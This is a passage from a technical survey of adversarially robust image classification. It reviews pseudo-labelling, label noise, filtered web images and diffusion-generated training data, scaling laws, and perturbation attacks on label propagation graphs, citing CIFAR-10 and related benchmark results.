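The guarantee weakens when every classifier in the set makes some robust errors, as is realistic for photographs. If the best classifier has a robust error of η, the method needs few labels to reach about 3η. Attias and colleagues proved that a learner with so few labels can't always get below about 1.5η, and that reaching η can take as many labels as the known lower limit for supervised learning. If η is 10%, the method would guarantee a robust error of about 30% with few labels, and no method using so few labels could guarantee less than about 15%.

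*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) gives a simpler second step for the same scheme. It compares the learner with the best classifier under a slightly larger perturbation budget. This relaxation gives an explicit upper bound on the number of unlabelled examples needed, which grows slightly faster than linearly with the dimension of the data.

### The trade-off with standard accuracy

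The two-Gaussian model can't explain why adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, because in that model the direction μ is both robust and best for standard accuracy. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, argue that the drop comes from having too few training examples. Tiny changes to an image don't alter the right answer, so a classifier can in principle be both accurate and robust. Adversarially trained networks reach 100% accuracy on their CIFAR-10 training images, with and without attacks, so they are flexible enough to fit both.

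Their example has one input and one output. Nearly all the inputs are whole numbers, and the correct output for each is the number itself. A permitted change moves an input slightly to either side without changing the correct output, so the true function is a staircase. Ordinary training on 40 examples fits a straight line, which is right at every whole number. Robust training has to flatten the curve around each training example, and the resulting partial staircase is wrong at whole numbers missing from the training set. With 25,000 examples, the training set includes them all and the problem disappears. The missing examples don't need true labels, because the straight line can supply the right ones. With 1,000 unlabelled points labelled this way, robust self-training had about the same test error as ordinary training.

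*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) turns this into a theorem about linear regression. A three-dimensional example shows how it works. Suppose the true weights on the inputs *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are 1, 0 and 1, the inputs are uncorrelated, and the average of *x*₁² is 1 while the average of *x*₂² is 10. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), which fixes the third weight at 1. Ordinary training picks the smallest weights that fit, so it sets the first two to 0, and its average squared error is 1.

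If we now add the example (1, 1, 0) with its correct output of 1, the smallest weights that fit are ½ and ½, and the error rises to 1 × ¼ + 10 × ¼ = 2.75. The extra example is correct, but fitting it puts weight on *x*₂, where the same mistake adds ten times as much error as on *x*₁.

Self-training uses unlabelled inputs to estimate which errors in the weights affect predictions most. Among all the weights that fit both examples, it chooses those whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs stay closest to the ordinary predictor's. These weights are 10/11 and 1/11, and the error is 0.09. In the general proof, the true weights satisfy all the constraints, and self-training picks the point satisfying them that is nearest to the ordinary solution, measuring distance by the effect on predictions. By Pythagoras' theorem, that point can't be further from the true weights than the ordinary solution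 is. The self-trained predictor's robust error also equals its standard error. The theorem assumes labels without noise, unlimited unlabelled inputs, and changes that never alter the correct output.

On CIFAR-10 the trade-off shrank but did not disappear. At a budget of 8/255, ordinary training reached 95.2% standard accuracy, adversarial training 87.3%, and adversarial training with 500,000 pseudo-labelled images 91.8%. With smaller budgets, the self-trained network was more accurate on unaltered images than the ordinarily trained network at every number of labels tested. Part of that gain may come from having more images, since ordinary training on the same pseudo-labelled images reached 96.4%.

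Fixed pseudo-labels seem to matter for standard accuracy as well as for robustness. Ten-step virtual adversarial training on the same 500,000 images reached 83.2% standard accuracy, lower than adversarial training on the labelled images alone. This fits the theorem, in which closeness to the ordinary predictor protects standard accuracy.

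## How many labels are needed, and how wrong they may be

Wrong pseudo-labels largely cancel out in the two-cloud model, but a deep network's errors are more systematic. A network trained on fewer true labels also makes more errors, so the number of true labels needed depends on how many wrong pseudo-labels robust training can tolerate.

### Mislabelling images on purpose

Uesato and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10. They set aside 20,000 training images to train the labelling networks and used a different 20,000 for robust training. In the second group, 4,000 images kept their true labels and 16,000 got pseudo-labels, which stayed fixed throughout training.

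The experiments used two kinds of wrong labels. One version replaced a chosen share of the labels with a random wrong class. The other used labels from networks trained on 500 to 20,000 images, with error rates ranging from 48% for the smallest training set to 7% for the largest. A weak network tends to make the same mistake on similar images, so its errors are correlated.

| Type of error | Range in which robust accuracy stayed nearly flat | Lead over robust training without unlabelled images, with about half the pseudo-labels wrong |
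|---|---|---|
| Random | 1% to 20% wrong | 8.0 points |
| From a weak labelling network | 7% to 23% wrong | 6.3 points |

Uesato and colleagues attribute this tolerance of wrong labels to the fact that most robust error comes from a lack of smoothness, which training can reduce without correct labels. A network that learns to call a truck a car still learns that tiny pixel changes shouldn't alter its answer. Training with online targets uses no pseudo-labels, so pseudo-label errors don't affect it.

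Ordinary training on pseudo-labels also copes with random errors, but with correlated ones it loses accuracy almost point for point.

Three details limit the result. The 4,000 true labels were always present, so when half the pseudo-labels were wrong, 40% of all labels were wrong. The attack was 20-step FGSM, which had overstated the benefit of unlabelled images in another of their experiments. And the baseline, robust training on 4,000 labels alone, was so low that a network 6 to 8 points above it is still far below one trained with true labels for all the images.

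### Evidence that label quality matters

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019) were much more concerned about wrong labels in *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?*. They kept 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels and trained a small network adversarially many times, varying the number of pseudo-labelled images and the share of pseudo-labels that were correct. For a fixed number of images, standard and robust accuracy rose significantly with label accuracy. Adding images helped when the labels were good and did more damage when they were bad.

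They therefore set out to improve the labeller. A network trained only on the 4,000 labelled images, as in robust self-training, labelled about 73% of the other images correctly. On SVHN, with 1,000 labels, the figure was about 82%. More unlabelled images can't improve such a labeller, because it never trains on them.

Their replacement, deep co-training, trains two networks together to agree on the unlabelled images, so that each can correct some of the other's mistakes. In a first version, the two networks became almost identical after about 350 passes through the data and then made the same mistakes. Zhang and colleagues prevented this by training each network on adversarial examples made against the other. Each network then learns to handle inputs that fool the other, which keeps the two different. The labels became 80% to 90% correct on CIFAR-10 and 89% to 92% correct on SVHN. Adversarial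 training on these labels gave higher standard and robust accuracy than training on the original ones, with two network designs and two kinds of adversarial training. The attacks had only 5 or 20 steps, so the size of the robust gain is less certain than its direction.

Wu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Semi-supervised Adversarial Robustness via Noise-aware Online Robust Distillation*, found that as the share of wrong pseudo-labels on CIFAR-100 rose from 30% to about 50%, standard accuracy fell by around 30% and robust accuracy by around 20%. These are presumably relative falls, because their best CIFAR-100 network with a tenth of the labels has a robust accuracy of only 23.9%, and a fall of 20 percentage points would leave almost nothing.

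### Why the results differ

The findings mostly cover different error rates. Uesato and colleagues found that robustness stayed flat until about 20% of the labels were wrong and then declined, while the decline on CIFAR-100 starts from 30%. Of the two labellers that Zhang and colleagues compared, the better one was wrong 10% to 20% of the time, which is within the flat range, and the worse one was wrong about 27% of the time, which is just outside it.

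For a given training set size and label error rate, having more classes leaves fewer correctly labelled images in each. Wu and colleagues trained on 45,000 images, or 4,500 per class on CIFAR-10 but only 450 on CIFAR-100. If half the labels are wrong, a CIFAR-100 class has 225 correctly labelled images left, a tenth as many as a CIFAR-10 class. Many CIFAR-100 classes also look alike, so a weak labeller will often confuse the same pairs.

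Such repeated confusions do more harm than random errors. If there are ten classes and half the labels are randomly wrong, half the trucks are still labelled "truck", and each other label appears on less than 6% of them. "Truck" stays the most common label for trucks until about 90% of the labels are wrong. But if the labeller calls most pickup trucks cars, "car" is the most common label for pickups, and adding more pickups labelled this way reinforces the mistake.

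Label errors generally reduce standard accuracy more than robust accuracy. If a network classifies 80% of unaltered images correctly but only 50% under attack, the attack already makes it misclassify 30% of the images. A reasonable labeller's mistakes probably include some of these images, because hard images tend to lie close to the decision boundary. Mislabelling them doesn't reduce robust accuracy, since the network would have misclassified them under attack anyway.

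A pseudo-label's influence also depends on the loss, which includes a penalty for changed predictions that doesn't depend on the label. Carmon and colleagues gave this penalty a weight of 6. Zhang and colleagues gave it a weight of 1 in their experiments with this type of loss, so the pseudo-label had much more influence.

### From 8,000 labels to 90

Carmon and colleagues varied the number of true labels while keeping the total number of images fixed. They kept between 2,000 and 32,000 CIFAR-10 labels, trained a labelling network on those images alone, and used it to label the rest of CIFAR-10 and their 500,000 web images. With 8,000 labels, robust accuracy was about the same as with TRADES trained on all 50,000, and with 2,000 labels it was only 2 points lower. In the low-label cases, the robust network was also slightly more accurate on unaltered images than the labelling network.

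These results used more than 8,000 labels, because the classifier that picked the 500,000 web images had trained on all of the CIFAR-10 labels. Carmon and colleagues argue that using a selection model trained on fewer labels would have made little difference to the results. They also expected better results from a labeller that learns from both labelled and unlabelled images, and later work confirmed this.

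Yang, Kong and Kim (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Low-Label Regime via Adaptively Weighted Regularization*, labelled images with FixMatch, which trains on confident pseudo-labels for distorted images. The unlabelled images were the rest of CIFAR-10, with no web images added. The table gives accuracy in percent for networks of the same design, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack at 8/255.

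| Method | True labels | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust self-training, labeller trained on labelled images only | 4,000 | 79.77 | 46.69 |
| Robust self-training, FixMatch labeller | 4,000 | 83.41 | 49.32 |
| Yang and colleagues' full method | 4,000 | 84.56 | 51.72 |
| Yang and colleagues' full method | 6,000 | 86.06 | 51.88 |
| TRADES | 50,000 | 83.90 | 51.72 |

Changing only the labeller raised robust accuracy by 2.6 points and standard accuracy by 3.6. The full method matched the robust accuracy of TRADES with 8% of the labels, and with 500 labels it reached 50.76%. These scores may be slightly too high, because Yang and colleagues write in one place that they chose the final network by its robust accuracy on the test set, though elsewhere they mention a validation set.

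Yang and colleagues' comparison with ARMOURED, an earlier low-label method that uses an ensemble to choose its pseudo-labels, shows that weak attacks can rank methods misleadingly. On CIFAR-10, ARMOURED had 55.12% robust accuracy under a seven-step projected gradient attack and 35.24% under AutoAttack, which is stronger. Yang and colleagues' method had 52.43% and 47.41% with the same network design.

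Wu and colleagues used as few as 45 labels with SNORD, which also starts from a semi-supervised labeller such as FixMatch. They compared it with their own implementation of Uesato and colleagues' UAT++, whose labeller trains only on the labelled images. The CIFAR-10 accuracies below are in percent, again under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| True labels | UAT++, standard | UAT++, robust | SNORD, standard | SNORD, robust |
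|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 24.87 | 11.25 | 71.71 | 47.12 |
| 90 | 31.79 | 17.93 | 76.83 | 49.74 |
| 450 | 49.75 | 27.16 | 80.60 | 49.47 |
| 2,250 | 70.41 | 42.69 | 81.96 | 49.29 |
| 4,500 | 76.34 | 46.11 | 82.73 | 49.14 |

Increasing the number of labels beyond 90 (nine per class) raises SNORD's standard accuracy by almost 6 points but leaves its robust accuracy flat, at least with this small network and no outside images. UAT++ loses more than three quarters of its robust accuracy between 4,500 labels and 45, so its apparent tolerance of bad labels in the 2019 experiment didn't extend to this range.

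A user with only 90 labels would probably get worse results. Wu and colleagues held back 5,000 training images, a tenth of the total, for validation, and such a user has no labelled set of that size for choosing settings.

Harder datasets need more labels. On CIFAR-100, SNORD's robust accuracy was 19.00% with 1% of the labels, 22.46% with 2% and 23.94% with 10%, while its standard accuracy rose from 35.44% to 52.03%. On the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, its robust accuracy was 16.70% with a fifth of the labels, compared with 17.35% for TRADES with all of them.

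### Better labellers and softer targets

Most of SNORD's gain comes from its semi-supervised labeller. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 labels, using it instead of a labeller trained only on labelled images raised robust accuracy from 31.68% to 48.72%. The rest of the method added 0.75 points. On CIFAR-100 with 5% of the labels, the labeller accounted for 8.3 of the 9.0 points gained.

Treating the labels as uncertain brings smaller gains. When a labeller gives "truck" a probability of 0.55 and "car" 0.45, an ordinary pseudo-label keeps only "truck". Distillation trains the robust network to match the labeller's full set of probabilities, so the network isn't forced to be certain of an answer that is nearly as likely to be wrong as right. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, distillation raised robust accuracy from 50.02% to 51.72% and left standard accuracy about the same.

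Wu and colleagues mix the two kinds of target. For an unlabelled image *x* with labeller probabilities *p*(*x*), the target is

$$\hat y=\lambda\,p(x)+(1-\lambda)\,y_{\mathrm{PL}},$$

where $y_{\mathrm{PL}}$ is a single class drawn at random according to *p*(*x*). Suppose the labeller gives cat 0.6 and dog 0.4, and λ is 0.5. The target is 0.8 cat and 0.2 dog in 60% of the draws, and 0.3 cat and 0.7 dog in the others. Each target leans clearly towards one class, but their average is still 0.6 and 0.4. Always choosing the top class would turn a doubtful label into a fixed one, and it gave worse results. The labeller also continues to train alongside the robust network, so an early mistake can disappear from the targets later.

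Yang and colleagues also change how much each unlabelled image counts towards smoothness. They multiply the penalty for a changed prediction by

$$w(x)=\tfrac12\sum_c p_T(c\mid x)\,p(c\mid x)+\tfrac12\Big(1-\sum_c p_T(c\mid x)\,p(c\mid x')\Big),$$

where $p_T$ gives the labeller's probabilities, *p* the robust network's, and *x′* is the attacked image. Suppose the labeller is certain that an image shows a truck. If the robust network gives "truck" 0.9 on the original and 0.2 on the attacked copy, the weight is 0.85. If it gives 0.9 and 0.8, the weight is 0.55, because there is little left to fix. If it gives 0.2 and 0.1, the weight is also 0.55, because making the network consistent about an answer that the labeller disputes is of less use. With 500 CIFAR-10 labels, these weights raised robust accuracy from 43.93% to 50.76%.

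The attack used in training can also account for the labeller's uncertainty. In *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation*, Ye, Kannan and Prasanna (2024) attack each image in the usual way, then move the result back towards the original until the wrong class's lead, or margin, is no more than a set limit. A binary search finds this point without a second attack. Images near the decision boundary therefore change less than those far from it. For unlabelled images, the margin is the top class's score minus the average of all the scores, weighted by the labeller's probabilities. If the attacked image scores 0.6 for dog and 0.3 for cat, the margin is 0.30 when the labeller gives cat a probability of 1, and 0.21 when it gives cat 0.7 and dog 0.3. Ye and colleagues report gains in both standard accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack.

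### Labels from a graph

Graph propagation is an obvious candidate for a better labeller, but no published experiment appears to have trained an image classifier adversarially on labels spread over a graph. Zhang and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that robust self-training can use labels from any source, and named graph-based models as one possibility, but they tested only co-training. Iscen and colleagues found graph labels more useful than the network's own, but used them only for ordinary training. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (Ghosh, Xu and Zhang, 2025) groups images by their features to choose which ones to train on, but still takes the labels from a network trained on the labelled images.

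On CIFAR-10, the potential gain looks small unless there are very few labels. *Fast Rates for Semi-Supervised Learning via Data-Augmentation Graph Regularization* (2026) reports 90.1% accuracy for a graph-based labeller using about 2,000 labels and fixed self-supervised features. A linear classifier on the same features did just as well. FixMatch reaches about 95% with 250 labels.

CIFAR-100 with four or five labels per class is a more promising case. Wu and colleagues blame SNORD's weak result there on inaccurate pseudo-labels, and with four labels per class, David and Weinshall's graph method was 6 points more accurate than a classifier's own labels. But it was still only 54.4% accurate, which is in the range where robust training suffers. A graph also tends to make correlated errors, because a wrong label spreads to a group of similar images, and networks learn such errors most easily.

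The closest work concerns networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the labelled nodes among many networks, which then vote. With 80 networks, each may have only about ten labels, and on one citation dataset the vote was only about 40% accurate. Label propagation followed by self-training supplied extra labels and raised accuracy to roughly 70–80%, close to the 79% of a single network trained on all the labels. Propagation worked best as the first step because it doesn't have to learn features from ten examples. The networks get ordinary training and the guarantee covers altered training data, so the result isn't evidence about robustness to perturbed test images.

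Other methods for such graphs do use robust training, but with a network's predictions as the labels. *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) requires every unlabelled node to stay on its currently predicted side of the decision boundary, at least a minimum distance away, under the worst permitted change. Much like online targets, this uses unlabelled data only for smoothness.

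*Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) identifies a flaw in earlier experiments that combined adversarial training with pseudo-labels. The test nodes were already in the training graph, so they received pseudo-labels before the attacker changed any edges. Most of the reported robustness came from this leak, and adversarial training without pseudo-labels could reduce robustness. A sufficiently flexible network reached almost perfect robustness by memorising the pseudo-label for each node's features. Tests of propagated labels on images would have to keep the test images out of the graph, or the classifier could appear robust for the same reason.

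## Which unlabelled data help: web images, generated images and their number

The first studies of robust self-training used unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images. This collection holds 79 million pictures, found by sending 75,062 words to image search engines and shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. Few of them show one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the search word is a poor guide to what a picture shows, so the researchers had to find the relevant pictures before training on them.

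### Filtering the web images

Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier with eleven classes, the ten from CIFAR-10 and one for everything else, which they represented with a million pictures whose search words don't occur in CIFAR-10. The classifier could tell CIFAR-10 images from other web images with 93.8% accuracy. After removing near-copies of the test images, they had 65.8 million candidates. For each CIFAR-10 class, they took the 50,000 images that the classifier assigned to it with the highest confidence. They estimate that 90% to 95% of the selected images are relevant, but many of the supposed frogs and deer show something else.

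Uesato and colleagues kept only pictures found with search words that match a CIFAR-10 class. They ranked these by the confidence of an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 and took the top 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000 per class.

Nobody checked these "uncurated" images one by one, but the filters that selected them depend on a lot of human labelling. Both classifiers learned from the CIFAR-10 labels, and a search word is a weak label. The people who built CIFAR-10 also rejected line drawings and pictures with more than one example of the object, so a classifier trained on the pictures they kept will tend to favour similar ones. Filtering by confidence also makes the later labelling easier, because it keeps the images that a similar network classifies most confidently. The gains from these images are therefore a poor guide to what the same number of random downloads would give.

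Carmon and colleagues also used their filter's accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images to help decide when to stop training it. This leaked a little information about the test set into the choice of training data, though probably too little to matter much.

### Relevance and amount

Carmon and colleagues tested how much relevance matters by replacing part of their 500,000 images with random pictures from the same collection, keeping the total fixed and using a small network to save computation. Under adversarial training, the gain from the extra images grew with the share that were relevant. It was noticeable when half were relevant, and at 80% it was about as large as with the original set. Random pictures alone gave almost no gain but did no harm. Networks trained with noise for certified accuracy were more sensitive to the share of relevant images, and did worse than with no extra images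 when a fifth or less were relevant.

Even after filtering, web images are less useful than images from the original dataset. When Uesato and colleagues repeated their 4,000-label experiment with filtered web images instead of unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, robust accuracy fell from 54.1% to 48.6%. The web images gave about three quarters of the gain that the CIFAR-10 images gave over training on the labels alone.

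Adding more images brings diminishing returns. In Carmon and colleagues' tests, 100,000 web images gave about half the gain of 500,000. Adding 40,000 did worse than adding none, which they attribute to training settings that didn't suit such a small set. They guessed that the benefit levels off at around 500,000 images for their network and computing budget, but warned against extrapolating. Taking more images from the web collection couldn't have settled the question, because few of the remaining ones were relevant and adding them would have lowered the quality.

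In Uesato and colleagues' experiments, adding more images eventually made the results worse. The table gives accuracy in percent for networks of the same size. Robust accuracy is measured under the MultiTargeted attack.

| Web images added | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (TRADES) | 84.92 | 52.58 |
| 100,000 | 86.04 | 52.64 |
| 200,000 | 85.85 | 53.35 |
| 500,000 | 78.34 | 48.99 |

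Uesato and colleagues attribute the fall to the larger number of off-topic images in the biggest set. If Carmon and colleagues' results carry over, this can't be the only cause, since even 500,000 random images did no harm in their experiments. The network may also have been too small. It already had trouble fitting 200,000 images, and Uesato and colleagues tried deeper networks only with that set. Half of each batch in Carmon and colleagues' training was labelled, which also limits the damage poor extra images can do.

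80 Million Tiny Images has since been withdrawn because it contains offensive pictures. Researchers still train on the 500,000 images that Carmon and colleagues selected from it, but most later studies generate their own images.

### Images from a generator

A generative model learns from a set of images to produce new ones like them. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) used a three-step method to replace the web collection with images from such a model.

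1. Train a generative model and an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.
2. Produce a large number of new images and let the classifier label them.
3. Train the final network adversarially on a mixture of real and generated images.

This is robust self-training with a different source of images. As before, the pseudo-labels come from the classifier, which is 95.68% accurate on the test set. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) had already followed Carmon and colleagues' procedure with images from three generators. Only the images from one of them, a diffusion model, stopped robust accuracy from falling late in training. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images in small steps, and can then turn pure noise into a new image.

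Gowal and colleagues obtained the following robust accuracies, in percent, by training on images generated by a diffusion model. The perturbation budget is 8/255, and each figure is the lower of the accuracies under AutoAttack and under a combination of attacks that includes MultiTargeted. The networks range from small (ResNet-18) to very large (WRN-70-16).

| Network | No extra images | 1 million generated | 100 million generated |
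|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.64 | not reported | 58.50 |
| WRN-28-10 | 54.44 | 60.73 | 63.38 |
| WRN-70-16 | 57.14 | 63.58 | 66.10 |

The best earlier result for the largest network trained with real images from outside CIFAR-10 was 65.87%, so generated images can replace web images, although it took 100 million of them. Ghosh and colleagues compared the two kinds of image using the same network and attack, and got 58.6% with 500,000 web images and 58.4% with a million generated ones.

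### How a generator can help when it has seen nothing new

The generator learns only from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, so its output can't contain information about the world that those images lack. In the two-cloud model, the minimum number of examples applies to every learning method, including one that trains a generator first. If the CIFAR-10 training set were below such a minimum, generated images could not help.

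Images from a generator trained only on the training set help, which suggests that ordinary adversarial training leaves much of the information in that set unused. A network can nearly memorise 50,000 images and their attacked versions, and then it learns little about the space between them, but it can't easily memorise 100 million images. The generator's design also includes assumptions about what images look like, and training on its samples passes these assumptions on to the classifier.

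Gowal and colleagues showed that even crude generated images can improve robustness. For each class, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to its 5,000 training images and drew 100,000 samples, which look like coloured smears. Training on a mixture of 80% real images and 20% samples raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points, about as much as switching from plain adversarial training to TRADES.

They explain this with three conditions that are together sufficient for a network of unlimited size. The labelling classifier must be right on all realistic images. The generator must not produce images that fool this classifier, and it is unlikely to do so by chance, because even strong attacks that use only a network's outputs need thousands of tries to find such an image. Every kind of realistic image must have some chance of being generated. An unlimited network can fit the smears without getting worse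 at anything else, but a real network uses some of its limited capacity on them, so better images help it more.

A test with five kinds of artificial image supports this. Gowal and colleagues took 10,000 images of each kind and found each one's nearest neighbour among the training images, the test images and the other artificial images, measuring distance in the features of a separate network. If the images followed the true distribution, a third of their nearest neighbours would be in each group. Mixup blends two training images, while BigGAN and StyleGAN2 are generators trained to produce images that a second network misclassifies as real. All figures are percentages, and the last column is the robust accuracy of WRN-28-10 after training with a million such images.

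| Kind of image | Nearest to a training image | Nearest to a test image | Nearest to another artificial image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 90.34 | 3.91 | 5.75 | not reported |
| Gaussian smears | 0.13 | 0.22 | 99.65 | 55.37 |
| BigGAN | 14.97 | 14.81 | 70.22 | 55.99 |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.13 | 27.22 | 44.65 | 58.17 |
| Diffusion model | 29.29 | 29.17 | 41.54 | 60.73 |

Mixup images are almost copies of the training images, which may be why such distortions do little for robust training. The diffusion model's images are as close to test images it never saw as to its training images, so it isn't just copying. StyleGAN2 scores slightly better than the diffusion model on FID, the usual measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, but its images are less useful for robustness. Gowal and colleagues warn that distances between features are only a rough guide.

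### The current best scores

Later gains came from better generators and much larger training runs. In 2023, Wang and colleagues trained the same type of network as Gowal and colleagues' largest, using 50 million images from a newer diffusion model. They reached 70.69%, 4.6 points higher than Gowal and colleagues, with half as many images.

Bartoldson and colleagues then trained a 94-layer network on 300 million different generated images, mixed with real ones at a ratio of one to seven. All robust accuracies in the table are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under AutoAttack or a stronger combination of attacks that includes it.

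| Method | Extra images | Robust accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES (2019) | None | 53.08 |
| Carmon and colleagues (2019) | 500,000 from the web | 59.53 |
| Gowal and colleagues (2021) | 100 million generated | 66.10 |
| Wang and colleagues (2023) | 50 million generated | 70.69 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | 300 million generated | 73.71 |

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists Bartoldson and colleagues' network as first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10. The top score in Bunzel's comparison, 75.28%, matches that of the same network modified with MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features and needs no new images. The two rankings may differ because RobustBench, as Croce and colleagues explain, also takes account of attacks designed against a particular network, which can lower its recorded robustness. All 98 of the CIFAR-10 networks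 that Bunzel took from the leaderboard date from 2024 or earlier, so the record seems not to have improved since then.

### Data, network size and computation

In Gowal and colleagues' results, going from ResNet-18 without extra images to WRN-70-16 with 100 million of them raises robust accuracy by 15.5 points. Adding only the images raises it by 7.9 points, and enlarging only the network raises it by 6.5. The remaining 1.1 points appear only when both change. As a rough division, machine-labelled data account for a little over half the gain, and network size for most of the rest.

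The effect of computation is harder to separate out, because training on more images takes longer. The runs with 100 million images lasted for the equivalent of 2,000 passes through CIFAR-10, compared with 400 for the others. But longer training doesn't help much without extra images, because the network overfits.

Bartoldson and colleagues studied the trade-off systematically. They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted the loss under attack with

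$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'.$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow, but *E′* remains however large both become. *B′* and *E′* depend on image quality, so poor images raise the loss that more data cannot remove.

Image quality also affects how best to use more computation. By one of their estimates, with ten times the computation and good images, the best choice is a network about 3.6 times as large and 2.7 times as many images. With their worst images, it is a network 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as many images, because adding more bad images helps little.

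The estimates implied that the network of Wang and colleagues was too large for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this with the same amount of computation. They trained a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million on more images, and it reached 71.59%, 0.9 points more than the larger network. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%, so the final training stage doesn't need the real images, although the generator does.

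"Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies" predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with unlimited perfect images. Matching human accuracy would take an estimated 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, while the paper's best network took a little over 10²¹. More generated images can't close the gap with a realistic amount of computation unless training methods also improve.

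### Keeping a fifth of the images

Ghosh and colleagues asked whether robust training needs all the extra images. They group the unlabelled images by their features in the labelling network, using k-means, which assigns each point to its nearest cluster centre. They prefer images that are almost equally far from their two nearest centres. An image at distances 5.0 and 5.1 ranks ahead of one at 2.0 and 6.0, since it probably lies near a boundary between classes, where a small change is most likely to change the predicted class. Too many such images cause overfitting, so they add others from further from the boundaries. When they used a fifth of the generated CIFAR-10 images, the best mixture was 40% boundary images and 60% others.

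Ghosh and colleagues can choose ambiguous images because the images in their pool are already relevant. The first studies kept the images that a network classified most confidently, but they started from an unfiltered web collection, where an ambiguous image would usually show none of the classes.

The table gives robust accuracy (in percent) under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, and training time in hours on one GPU. The training times exclude image generation.

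| Extra images used | Web images, accuracy | Web images, hours | Generated images, accuracy | Generated images, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 10.7 | 49.2 | 10.7 |
| Random fifth | 54.2 | 14.3 | 54.2 | 14.3 |
| Fifth chosen by clustering | 57.8 | 14.8 | 57.2 | 15.3 |
| All | 58.6 | 28.5 | 58.4 | 57.1 |

Choosing images by clustering gives accuracy about one point lower than using all of them, but clearly higher than choosing at random. A tenth of the images was enough on SVHN (75.2% against 75.3%) but not on CIFAR-10, where accuracy with web images fell to 55.3%. Choosing the images on which the labelling network was least confident worked less well, perhaps because networks are often overconfident and the least confident images include outliers.

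Some of the saving comes from stopping earlier. Networks trained on fewer images peaked after 100 passes, while those trained on all the images took 200 to 400. When Ghosh and colleagues also stopped the full runs at 100 passes, the run with all the web images reached 57.6%, only 0.2 points below the clustering method. The full run with generated images reached 55.9%, so selection added 1.3 points there.

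They also adjusted the diffusion model to produce boundary images directly, which avoids generating a million images and discarding most of them. The total time, including generation, fell from 61.0 hours to 15.7, while accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 58.4% to 57.4%. Generating 100 million images with their original diffusion model would take about 16 days on the same processor, so the saving would matter more for larger sets.

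### Beyond small photographs

In tests by Gowal and colleagues, generated images helped on other small-image datasets, by 4.1 points on SVHN and 5.1 on Tiny ImageNet. The Tiny ImageNet result is less clear-cut because the generator was trained on the full ImageNet dataset, which has far more images than the classifier's training set.

On ImageNet itself the gain was much smaller. Five million generated images raised a 152-layer network's robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255 from 44.44% to 45.30% and left its standard accuracy almost unchanged. ImageNet already has about 1.28 million labelled images, so the generated ones increased the training set only about fivefold, while a million generated images increased CIFAR-10's more than twentyfold. Large, detailed photographs are also harder to generate than CIFAR-10's small images.

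Ghosh and colleagues tested a medical task with 852 labelled chest X-rays and up to 5,910 unlabelled ones, at a large perturbation budget of 0.1. Robust accuracy was 58% with all the unlabelled images, 56% with a tenth chosen by clustering, and 53% with a random tenth. These differences are too small to interpret because the test set has about 170 images, so three percentage points is about five images. Guessing between the two equally common classes would score 50%.

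Bartoldson and colleagues tested only indirectly how robust a model that handles both images and text is. They showed GPT-4 the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best network, and it identified 44% of them, compared with about 64% for three members of the research team. The attack had targeted a different network, so the test measures how well the attack transfers to GPT-4. An attack aimed at GPT-4 would probably lower its score.

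## Attacks on label propagation: perturbed points and edges

Label propagation is transductive, so an attacker has to change the graph by moving a point or by adding or removing edges. In the attacks below, the given labels stay correct. Tampering with the training data is a separate problem.

In the four-node chain, node A has label 1, node B has label 0, and the unlabelled nodes u₁ and u₂ settle at 5/6 and 2/3, so both get label 1. Suppose an attacker moves u₂ towards B, which raises the weight of the edge u₂–B from 0.25 to 2. Averaging over neighbours now gives u₁ = (1 + u₂)/2 and u₂ = u₁/3, so u₁ = 0.6 and u₂ = 0.2. The label of u₂ changes to 0, and u₁ keeps label 1 by a smaller margin.

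A much smaller move would have been enough. If the edge u₂–B has weight *w*, u₂ has the value 1/(1 + 2*w*), which drops below ½ when *w* exceeds ½. If a weight of 1 corresponds to a distance of σ, the edge starts out about 1.54σ long, and u₂ changes class once the edge is shorter than 1.30σ. The attacker therefore has to move u₂ by about a quarter of σ. The move would probably also weaken its link to u₁, and then the class would change even sooner.

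### Which edge to attack

The effect of a small change to any edge has an exact formula. For a target node *t* and an edge between nodes *x* and *y*,

$$\frac{\partial f(t)}{\partial w_{xy}}=-\big(f(x)-f(y)\big)\big(g(x)-g(y)\big).$$

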